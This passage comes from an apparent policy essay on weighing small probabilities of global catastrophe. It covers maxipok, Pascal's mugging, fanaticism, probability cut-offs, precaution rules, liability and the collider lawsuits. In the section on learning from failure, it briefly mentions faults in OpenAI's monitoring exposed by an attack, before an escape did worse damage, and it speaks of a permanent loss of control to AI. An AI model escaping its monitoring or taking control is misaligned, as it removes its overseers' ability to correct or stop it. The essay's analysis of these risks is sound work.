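Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone assumes that the survivors' descendants eventually make up the lost numbers. In 2025 the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden tested this assumption against three standard models of how many children people have.

In the first model, culture determines family size. If half of humanity dies, the survivors have as many children each as they would have had anyway, so the population permanently stays at half of what it would have been. In the second, named after Thomas Malthus, land and other resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, grow richer and have more children until the numbers recover. In this model, anything that permanently expands the supply of resources also permanently increases the population, which might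 do as much good as preventing extinction. In the third model, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children. In a large disaster, this can make the population loss grow.

Their most general result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion, such as a nuclear war that kills half the population and levels half the factories. Each survivor then has as much equipment as before, so wages and family sizes do not change, and the population remains half as large as it would have been. Half of the people who would have lived in the future are therefore lost, so the war does as much long-term damage per immediate death as extinction would.

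Alexandrie and Eden accept that preventing extinction is valuable but deny that it is uniquely so. Their comparison assumes that the last dollar governments spend on each danger already saves the same number of present lives. If governments neglect extinction more than other dangers, extra money spent preventing it could still achieve more. The models may also fail over long periods. It is hard to believe that a loss of population today would still matter in a million years just because family sizes had stayed the same. But anyone whose case for preventing extinction relies on a billion-year future cannot easily make this objection.

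William MacAskill and Guive Assadi attack maxipok more directly in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Suppose that terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, and 5 per cent less valuable, for ever. If a future without it is worth 100, the expected values are:

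without a world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

with a world government: 1 × 95 = 95

Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, because it makes an existential catastrophe less likely, even though it also makes the expected future worse. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people who care about the far future should also try to improve the values and institutions that might become permanent, particularly those that shape advanced AI.

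Maxipok would escape the objection if nearly all possible futures were either very good or almost worthless, since then only the chance of a very good one would matter. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe this and reject them all:

- Any decent civilisation might gradually discover what is best and pursue it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is best and not care.
- Value might have a ceiling that any happy, prosperous future would nearly reach. But badness seems to have no floor, because a hell with ten times as many victims is far worse, so futures could still differ enormously.
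- The best use of resources might be so much better than all others that only futures devoted to it count. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that rival groups could divide the resources, which would allow any value in between.

The example shows that maxipok fails as an exact rule, but Bostrom never claimed it was one. How often the rule goes wrong in practice depends on whether today's choices about institutions can last for millions of years. If the world government reduced the future's value by only 0.5 per cent, or if it collapsed after 300 years, maxipok would give the right answer. No human institution has lasted long enough to show that such permanence is possible, although advanced AI might make it possible.

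### Where the two arguments part

The table applies both arguments to a world of 8 billion people, using Bostrom's figure for the future and assuming that none of the objections succeeds.

| Outcome | Present lives lost | Future lives lost on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent die and the survivors certainly recover | 7.92 billion | Very few by comparison |
| 99 per cent die, with a 1 in 100 chance of no recovery | 7.92 billion | 10¹⁴ |
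| Everyone dies | 8 billion | 10¹⁶ |
| Nobody dies, but people lose everything worthwhile about the future for good | 0 | The equivalent of 10¹⁶ |

If only present lives count, a global catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people is almost as bad as extinction. In the American example, the programme would be worth $478 billion if it prevented such a catastrophe and $483 billion if it prevented extinction. If future lives count fully, extinction is more than a million times worse than a catastrophe from which humanity is certain to recover. Counting only present lives also gives no weight to a permanent loss of control to AI that kills nobody, because the value of a statistical life measures only deaths.

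Whether future lives count affects which dangers take priority. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent. Someone who counts only present lives would therefore give high priority to preventing nuclear war, while someone who also counts future lives would move some of the money to AI and engineered pandemics. They would also disagree about refuges where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild, because a refuge would save very few people now living but might save humanity's future.

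Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think that governments should rely on cost-benefit analysis. They argue that the argument from future generations would justify cutting pensions and medical care for minute reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They also expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify most of the achievable reduction in risk. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of starting an outbreak, and an outbreak has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. Because the cheapest measures come first, they reduce the benefit of the more expensive ones.

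This argument is persuasive as long as governments spend too little to carry out the cheap measures. But it doesn't imply that governments should ignore future people altogether. Shulman and Thornley would count citizens' moral concern for them as a benefit in its own right. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's distant future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges.

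### Grounds other than adding up lives

People can also object to catastrophic risks without adding up lives. A company that exposes millions of people to a chance of death for its own profit, without their consent, arguably wrongs them even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. Because this objection depends on who creates the risk and who benefits, it applies to a laboratory or an AI developer but not to an asteroid.

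Other reasons to value humanity's survival come from the ties between generations. In *The Precipice*, Ord draws on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Each generation inherits knowledge and institutions it could not have made alone, and since it cannot repay its ancestors, it may owe something to its successors. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many activities, such as searching for a cure for cancer or adding to a musical tradition, would lose much of their point if nobody came afterwards. These arguments give people who reject Bostrom's arithmetic a reason to consider extinction worse than the deaths it involves, without relying on 10¹⁶ future lives or a discount rate. They do not settle how much a government should spend to prevent it.

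## Deciding how much a very small probability should count

Judging choices by expected loss becomes awkward when the possible loss has no limit, because a tiny cut in risk can outweigh a large and certain benefit. Bostrom estimates that if minds can run on computers, the future could contain at least 10⁵² lives. Someone who judges by expected loss and gives that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right would still have to prefer a 1 in 10²⁰ cut in the risk of extinction to saving a billion people for certain. Nobody could detect a change in risk that small or tell whether a policy had caused it.

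### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom told a story about this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), developing an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the expected benefit is:

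10¹⁸ days ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 days

The mugger's promised reward, multiplied by the small probability that he will deliver it, is worth more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more. A government that reasoned like Pascal would give the most money to whoever described the worst disaster.

One reply is that Pascal's credence should fall as the promise grows. If it falls at least as fast, a bigger promise gains the mugger nothing. This reply works well against someone who can make up any number, but less well when the size of the loss comes from evidence, such as the number of people alive or how long the Earth will stay habitable. Pascal might also decide that the mugger is just as likely to punish gullible people as to reward them, in which case the two possibilities cancel out, as they did for the dropped pencil.

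### The case for accepting fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that Pascal's reasoning is right in principle. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), which defines it as the claim that for any probability above zero, and any modest good that is certain, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain good. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research that has a minute chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the distant future. Wilkinson's intuition favours the bednets, but he thinks that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it.

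He gives several reasons to distrust the intuition. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies show that people handle small probabilities badly. But the fact that people in the insurance study were wrong to ignore a 1 per cent chance is weak evidence that they would also be wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

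A stronger argument for fanaticism proceeds in small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only a thousandth, so each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 swaps, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

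Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of these unattractive features:

- Recklessness: a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize can be better than any certain good. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: at some point it is reasonable to refuse an exchange that barely lowers the chance of winning, however much larger the prize becomes.
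- Non-transitivity: each ticket can be better than the one before it, although the last is not better than the first.

Few officials could work with non-transitivity, because it can leave them with no best option. In practice the choice is between recklessness and timidity.

### What each answer costs

The simplest way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that once the world contains enough good, more good adds almost no value. But then the importance of helping someone today depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. Wilkinson objects that a government might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing a policy, although nothing it does can affect them. A limit is even harder to accept for harms. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that another year of suffering becomes less bad because many others have already suffered.

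Recklessness also has strange results. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any certain finite benefit. A finance ministry that followed this rule would choose between hospitals and flood defences by asking which was more likely to produce an infinite benefit. Under one popular method of handling moral uncertainty, anyone who gives recklessness any credence at all must act recklessly.

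The philosopher Bradley Monton avoids these results by ignoring probabilities below some cut-off. He argued in 2019 that maximising expected value is a good policy only for someone who faces similar choices often enough for the outcomes to average out, and that people live only once. Wilkinson replies that the world's fate depends on the choices of very many people, so enough fanatical bets will eventually succeed.

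But averaging would require a very large number of bets. If all 8 billion people on Earth each made one independent bet with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success, the chance that anyone would win is about 1 in 12.5 billion. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but this gives a government on Earth little reason to spend its budget on such a bet. The averaging argument also fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to make another bet after one loss.

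### Where to put a cut-off

People who favour a cut-off disagree widely about where it should be. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought such men sensibly ignored. Monton suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself, which makes Buffon's cut-off about 200 billion times higher.

Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, defends ignoring some small probabilities on practical grounds. He argues that people cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any reasonable rule must let them treat a probability very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would then apply to the cut-off. If people may ignore anything below *e*, they should be allowed a little error about *e*, and so may ignore anything below 2*e*, then 3*e*, until they may ignore everything. This is a problem for Smith's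 justification but not for every cut-off, because a cut-off can be somewhat arbitrary and still stay fixed, as a speed limit does.

The more practical problem is that a cut-off can give different answers depending on how people divide a risk. Suppose a government ignores any yearly risk below 1 in a million, and a thousand laboratories each have a 1 in 100 million chance per year of releasing a virus that would kill 100 million people.

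| How the government counts the risk | Yearly probability | Expected deaths it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory separately | 1 in 100 million | 0 |
| All the laboratories together | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 a year |

The laboratories and the virus are the same in both rows. A company could therefore stay below the cut-off by splitting a dangerous project into many small ones. The period matters too, because a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million is below the cut-off but adds up to about 1 in 20,000 over a century. To prevent these problems, the government would have to apply the cut-off to the combined risk from every source over a fixed period. It would still have to choose the period and decide which sources belong together.

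Even a workable cut-off might not remove the far future from the calculation. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that people can ignore small probabilities, and so escape Pascal's mugging, without undermining the case for caring about the distant future. This is plausible where many people act together, because their combined effect on a risk can be well above the cut-off even when each person's contribution is below it.

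### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that cost-benefit analysis can break down even when nobody invents a story about magic. His "dismal theorem" concerns what a society should give up today to be sure of having one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. In simplified form:

value today of one extra unit later = β × E[C^(−η)]

*C* is future consumption as a multiple of today's. The exponent *η* measures how much more an extra unit of consumption is worth to poorer people, *β* is a discount for time, and E means the average over all possible futures. If *η* is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as it is today to a society that has lost 90 per cent of its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99 per cent.

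The result depends on how quickly the probability falls as the disasters get worse. Suppose the chance of consumption dropping to a tenth is 1 in 10, to a hundredth 1 in 100, to a thousandth 1 in 1,000, and so on. These possibilities add 10, 100 and 1,000 to the average, and the total grows without limit. Such a distribution has a "fat tail". If the chances were instead 1 in 10, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion, the possibilities would add 10, 1 and 0.001, for a total of about 11.

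Weitzman argued that ignorance produces fat tails. People who have never observed an extreme event do not know how variable the world is, so they cannot justify assuming that probability falls quickly as events become more extreme. The theorem then implies that society should sacrifice an unlimited amount now for a little security later. He did not recommend this and instead proposed capping the loss with something like the value of a statistical life, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. His main subject was climate change, though he noted that biotechnology, nanotechnology and runaway computer systems might raise the same problem.

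William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail of the probability distribution has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up nearly everything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, but people accept small risks of death for minor benefits, as when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in his model of the climate and the economy. He concluded that a collapse would require a climate very sensitive to greenhouse gases, very steep damage, and governments that did nothing as the evidence accumulated.

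Nordhaus is right that the infinite answer comes from the formula, not from anything known about the climate. It would also be useless as advice, because if it held for several dangers at once, it would justify spending the whole budget on each of them. Weitzman is still right about the more modest point that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on the outcomes analysts know least about.

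### Rules an official could use

An official who has to approve or reject a technology needs a rule for weighing very small probabilities. The technology might be a vaccine made from an engineered virus that spreads from person to person, so that people become immune without visiting a clinic. Researchers have tried something similar on rabbits on a Spanish island. The numbers that follow are invented. The vaccine would save 50,000 lives a year for ten years. There is a 1 per cent chance that the virus is unstable and, if it is, a 1 per cent chance that it turns into a disease that kills a billion people. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 1 in 10,000.

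Expected value favours releasing the vaccine, which would save 500,000 lives and cause 100,000 deaths on average, for a net gain of 400,000. The official should refuse only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 2,000. But if the new disease also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, and the official counted Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss would rise by a billion lives and the official should clearly refuse.

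Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst result of releasing the vaccine is a billion deaths, and the worst result of refusing is 500,000, so the official refuses. Maximin ignores probabilities, so the official would refuse even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion.

Bostrom also objects that nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so under maximin every option has extinction as its worst case. The rule then favours whatever people would enjoy most if extinction were near, which Bostrom describes as "partying as if there were no tomorrow". A defender could restrict the rule to harms that the decision might cause, but the official would then ignore a natural pandemic that the vaccine might have prevented.

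A safety threshold sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. If the limit is one in a million, the official rejects the vaccine because its risk is 100 times too high. A threshold is easier to enforce than an expected-value calculation because nobody has to put a value on the benefits. But ignoring the benefits can be wasteful, since the official would have to reject the vaccine even if it saved 50 million lives a year.

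In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2006) recommends precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. His reasons are that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and that risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they do not. If good evidence supports the figure of 1 in 10,000, his approach stays close to expected value, perhaps with an extra margin of safety. If the figure is a guess, he would give the worst case much more weight, and might even use maximin.

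His other rule is for harms that nobody can undo. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) Sunstein argues that regulators who lack information about such a harm should pay for an "option", meaning that they accept a cost now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. In the vaccine example, the official could order a year of contained trials. Suppose that these would reveal for certain whether the virus is unstable, and that the delay costs 50,000 lives:

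release now: 500,000 − 100,000 = 400,000 lives saved on average

trial first: 0.99 × 450,000 = 445,500 lives saved on average

The trial is better by 45,500 lives, even though it will probably find nothing wrong. The trial would not be worthwhile if it could not detect the fault or if the virus might escape from it.

| Rule | Decision on the vaccine | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
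| Expected value | Release | A risk above 1 in 2,000, or counting future lives |
| Maximin | Refuse | A worse disaster that could follow from refusing |
| Threshold of one in a million | Refuse | Evidence that the risk is at least 100 times lower |
| Catastrophic harm principle | Depends on how well founded the 1 in 10,000 is | Better evidence about the virus |
| Irreversible harm principle | Hold a trial first | A trial that is slow, unsafe or uninformative |

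The irreversible harm principle works best here because the burden of gathering information is small compared with the possible loss. Applying it requires no separate theory of value, since an expected-value calculation that included the trial as an option would lead to the same choice.

### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein is also a leading critic of the broad precautionary principle. He argues that if it forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Releasing the vaccine might kill a billion people, but withholding it will allow 500,000 deaths and may leave the world unprotected against a natural outbreak. People often overlook this because they notice the risks of a new technology more easily than the risks it would remove.

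Sunstein's narrower principles avoid part of the difficulty by giving catastrophic and irreversible harms priority over ordinary ones. They offer less guidance when either choice could lead to catastrophe. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes this kind of choice, in which a society must decide whether to use a technology that would greatly improve life if it works but might end civilisation if it fails. Baum compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most healthy people would refuse, but someone who was sick and too poor to afford treatment might reasonably accept.

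Baum's best example is injecting particles into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and cool the planet. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise quickly while people were already struggling with the first disaster. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could even cause extinction. But without the injections, global warming could make large areas too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. Whether the injections are a reasonable risk therefore depends on how bad warming would be without them.

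The dilemma usefully corrects Wilson's treaty argument, which never estimates what would be lost through delay. However, it presents only two choices, using a technology or refusing it, when a government can often study the technology, make it safer, or get the same benefit another way. Mirror bacteria pose hardly any dilemma because chemists can make mirror drugs without them. Advanced AI poses a much harder one because nobody knows how many of its medical and scientific benefits a slower or more limited version would provide.

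### Reactors and asteroids

Governments already act on small probabilities, usually without a theory about fanaticism. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals under which a nuclear power plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's existing risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. To check compliance, the commission's staff use a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core.

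The worldwide record is worse than that target. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of those reactors operated under other countries' rules, so American plants may still meet the goal, but the record is a reason for regulators to compare calculated probabilities with actual accidents.

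Asteroids are a better precedent for global catastrophe, because a very large one could cause extinction. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal by about 2011. Congress also asked for 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half of them by 2025. These surveys let astronomers work out which asteroids are dangerous while there is still time to act. In 2022 NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids by crashing a spacecraft into a small one, which shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million.

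Astronomers followed a similar sequence with 2024 YR4, an asteroid discovered in December 2024. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a formal warning. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, and then new observations cut it to about 0.004 per cent within a week.

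The estimated probability rose because the measurements improved, not because anyone made a mistake. While the orbit was uncertain, the Earth was one small target in a wide band of possible positions. As measurements narrowed the band, the Earth took up a larger share of it, until it fell outside the likely part. Astronomers used telescope time to study a 1 per cent risk, and nobody launched a spacecraft. Under Sunstein's irreversible harm principle, that is the right response when there are still almost eight years to act. Risks from AI and bioengineering can seldom be measured so clearly, and they seldom have a known deadline.

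### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He supports this principle with the loss of the American space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven people on 28 January 1986. He thinks that people forget the principle when they talk about AI.

Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that rubber seals called O-rings might fail in cold weather. The night before the launch, they argued against it for hours. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. One official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually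 flew 135 times and two were lost, a rate of about 1 in 68.

Price argues that someone who wants to set aside a warning of human extinction needs far better evidence than someone who wants to investigate it. Similarly, an emergency room sends many healthy people for heart tests, because missing a heart attack is much worse than testing someone unnecessarily. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing warnings of extinction from AI as "fearmongering narratives" when the journal had no comparable body of expertise to set against them.

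Price uses airline safety as a standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is hard to apply because nobody can say what corresponds to one flight. It could be a year of using AI, the release of a model, or the whole transition to machines more capable than people, and each interpretation allows a very different total risk.

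A low bar for taking a danger seriously justifies research, monitoring and listening to engineers, such as those who asked to delay the *Challenger* launch until the weather was warmer. Grounding every aircraft or stopping all work on AI would mean giving up much more, so it needs a stronger case.

Price considers the objection that his principle leads to Pascal's mugging, so that people could prohibit anything by alleging a big enough disaster. He accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, and would rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he denies that it applies to AI, because the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster "are very far from tiny". The published estimates are unreliable, but they support him. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project put the risk at about 1 in 1,000.

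### Where the dispute stops mattering

Whether a government needs to take a side on fanaticism depends on how much its policy would change the probability of a catastrophe. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the boundaries are roughly these:

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Present lives saved on average | Does the dispute matter? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | More than 800,000 | No, because even Buffon's cut-off would not exclude it |
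| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million | 800 to 800,000 | Very little, because governments already regulate smaller harms at such probabilities |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 8 billion | 1 to 800 | Only for measures too expensive to justify by present lives |
| Less than 1 in 8 billion | Less than 1 | Yes, because nearly the whole case depends on future lives or unlimited value |

Shulman and Thornley expect their programme to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000, so a government can judge it without deciding whether Wilkinson or Monton is right.

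An individual donor who gives $2,000 towards the programme's $400 billion cost, however, would reduce the probability of catastrophe by only about 1 in 200 billion. At 5 billion deaths per catastrophe, that saves 0.025 present lives on average, compared with one life from the bednets in Wilkinson's example. A donor who still prefers the programme has to count future people and accept that a chance of 1 in 200 billion is worth paying for.

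## Testing whether markets, courts and scientists' own judgement suffice

A government can accept that a small chance of catastrophe matters and still see no need for new rules, because societies already have ways to control dangerous activities. Customers avoid unsafe products, injured people sue, engineers learn from accidents, and scientists refuse to do reckless experiments. Anyone who wants special governance has to show that these controls do not work well enough for catastrophic risks.

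### Markets

Markets supply safety well when the person who pays for it also gets the benefit, as when a driver buys better brakes. Protection from a global catastrophe is a global public good: it benefits people everywhere, whether or not they paid for it. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) point out that markets usually supply too little of such goods, and that even a large country acting in its citizens' interests may do the same.

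Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and brings benefits worth $100 billion, spread evenly over the world's people. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so their share is worth $4 billion. A US government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will refuse to pay, even though the total benefits are ten times the cost. It may also hope that another country will pay instead. These incentives explain why countries spend too little, but not why they spend almost nothing, since Shulman and Thornley calculated that a large programme would be worth its cost to the United States alone.

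Future generations add to the problem because they cannot vote, buy insurance, sue, or pay anyone to protect them, as the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh explains in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

The prospect of dying in an extinction themselves may not make a company's owners careful enough. A founder who values their own life at $14.2 million, the US Transportation Department's figure, would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,420. The same chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths among everyone else. A founder who hopes to make a billion dollars could therefore rationally take a risk that imposes an enormous expected loss on other people.

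Even *Apocalypse Next*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, cites evidence that markets do not price risk correctly.

### Liability and insurance

The law can make a company pay for the harm it does, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage, which Bostrom and Cirkovic would count as a global catastrophe. Then:

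expected harm to the world = $10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion a year

expected cost to the firm = $10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million a year

A safety system that halves the risk for $50 million a year would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $5 million. A firm that considers only its own finances will not buy it. Raising the damages would not change its decision, because the existing damages would already bankrupt it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

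Japanese law made Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable without limit for the 2011 accident, but the government took control of the company to keep it in business. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost of the accident at about $190 billion.

Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer with more money than the firm insisted on better safety. Insurers can price house fires because they have records of how often fires happen, which is in about 1 house in 300 each year, according to the Australian Treasury lecture. They have no such records for engineered pandemics, and a $10 trillion loss would be more than ten times the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The US Congress faced a smaller version of this problem in 1957, when insurers would not cover the worst possible nuclear accident. It capped the industry's liability,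 now at about $16 billion per accident. Insurance could not cover extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim and, as Sundaram (2023) observes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, no insurer could pay out.

The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy for AI. When a system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The firm would then pay while it still had money and its victims were alive. This might work for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but not for a catastrophe with no smaller accidents before it.

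### Learning from failure

Beckstead and Ord rule out trial and error for existential risks because extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Survivors of a global catastrophe could learn, but only after millions of people had died.

People can still learn from near misses when small failures have the same causes as large ones. A virus that infects one laboratory worker may have escaped through a torn glove or faulty valve, and the same fault could start a pandemic. The Hugging Face attack likewise exposed faults in OpenAI's monitoring before an escape did worse damage. But some dangers might give no such warning. For example, the first mirror bacterium to survive outdoors could already be impossible to contain.

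People also have to act on what they learn. The Australian Treasury lecture lists SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings, yet in early 2020 many rich countries had too little protective equipment and testing capacity for COVID-19. A near miss can even encourage complacency. Several space shuttles had returned with damaged O-rings before *Challenger* exploded, and managers took the safe landings as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

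### The collider lawsuits

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, planned to start the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. Opponents claimed that the machine endangered the whole planet and asked courts in several countries to stop it, but all these attempts failed.

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others, arguing that the American government should have studied the Large Hadron Collider's environmental effects before supporting it. Wilson calls Wagner a nuclear physicist, but Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes him as a retired radiation safety officer and Sancho as a science writer. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), on 26 September 2008. She held that American involvement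 was too small for US environmental law to apply. By then the collider had started and broken down.

Wagner appealed. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges ruled that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case at all. To have standing, he had to show:

1. an injury, which requires at least a "credible threat of harm";
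2. that the defendant's conduct caused it;
3. that a ruling in his favour would probably put it right.

The judges found that he had shown none of these, and that his fear was speculative. The United States was only an observer at CERN and had no control over it, so the missing environmental study could not cause the Earth's destruction. Nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling would not have affected the collider.

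Wilson reports only the first reason, and concludes that American courts are closed to nearly all such challenges because catastrophic risks are usually improbable. But Wagner would have lost for either of the other two reasons even if the danger had been well established. The decision is also not a precedent. It is therefore weak evidence of how an American court would treat a case against an American company.

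The German biochemist Otto Rössler and other opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports that the court refused but had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. According to Wilson, the court refused in a short email that gave no reasons, and he could find no later ruling.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court, gave much fuller reasons. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km from CERN, wanted Germany to press for lower collision energies until somebody had disproved the danger empirically. She argued that Germany, as a CERN member state, had a constitutional duty to protect her life.

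The court agreed that the state has such a duty, and that the worse a possible harm is, the lower the probability at which the state must act. For an apocalyptic harm, current scientific and technical knowledge must rule out the danger for all practical purposes. If experts discuss a comprehensible way the catastrophe could happen, or cannot completely exclude one, the government must take precautions or stay out of the project. But citizens have to live with purely hypothetical dangers, where doubts about safety go beyond what is reasonable.

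*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the woman lost because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. The scientists she relied on claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most physicists thought the models' assumptions were impossible. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that if an unrefuted warning were enough, officials could not tell serious warnings from idle prophecies. It left the scientific judgement to the government because a court cannot settle a dispute among physicists.

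### Whether the courts were right

Wilson concludes that neither domestic nor international courts can handle improbable catastrophes. He writes that the judges had no scientific expertise and dismissed the cases before anyone could cross-examine the experts. He also thinks courts need to consider how large a harm would be as well as how likely it is, but the German court explicitly did both.

There is a good case that the judges were right. The physical arguments for safety were strong, and the collider has since run for years without harming the Earth. If a court had to stop every project that somebody could connect with the end of the world, plaintiffs could block projects with far-fetched claims of catastrophe, as in the Pascal's mugging problem. CERN also has legal immunity in its member states. A government can hire its own physicists, whereas a court mostly relies on the evidence the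 parties present.

Judicial deference may leave the science without an independent check. The German courts deferred to the government, which relied on the prevailing scientific view, and most of the safety studies came from CERN. Eric Johnson, an American law professor, thinks judges can do better without becoming physicists. He proposes two tests in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

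First, a judge should look at who made a safety assessment and what kind of argument they used. Career stakes, loyalty to a group and pressure from superiors are reasons for doubt. A long argument with many assumptions is another, because it leaves more room for bias than a simple one. Second, the judge should compare what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, dismissed the collider's risk as negligible, but wrote of the financial crisis that experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest.

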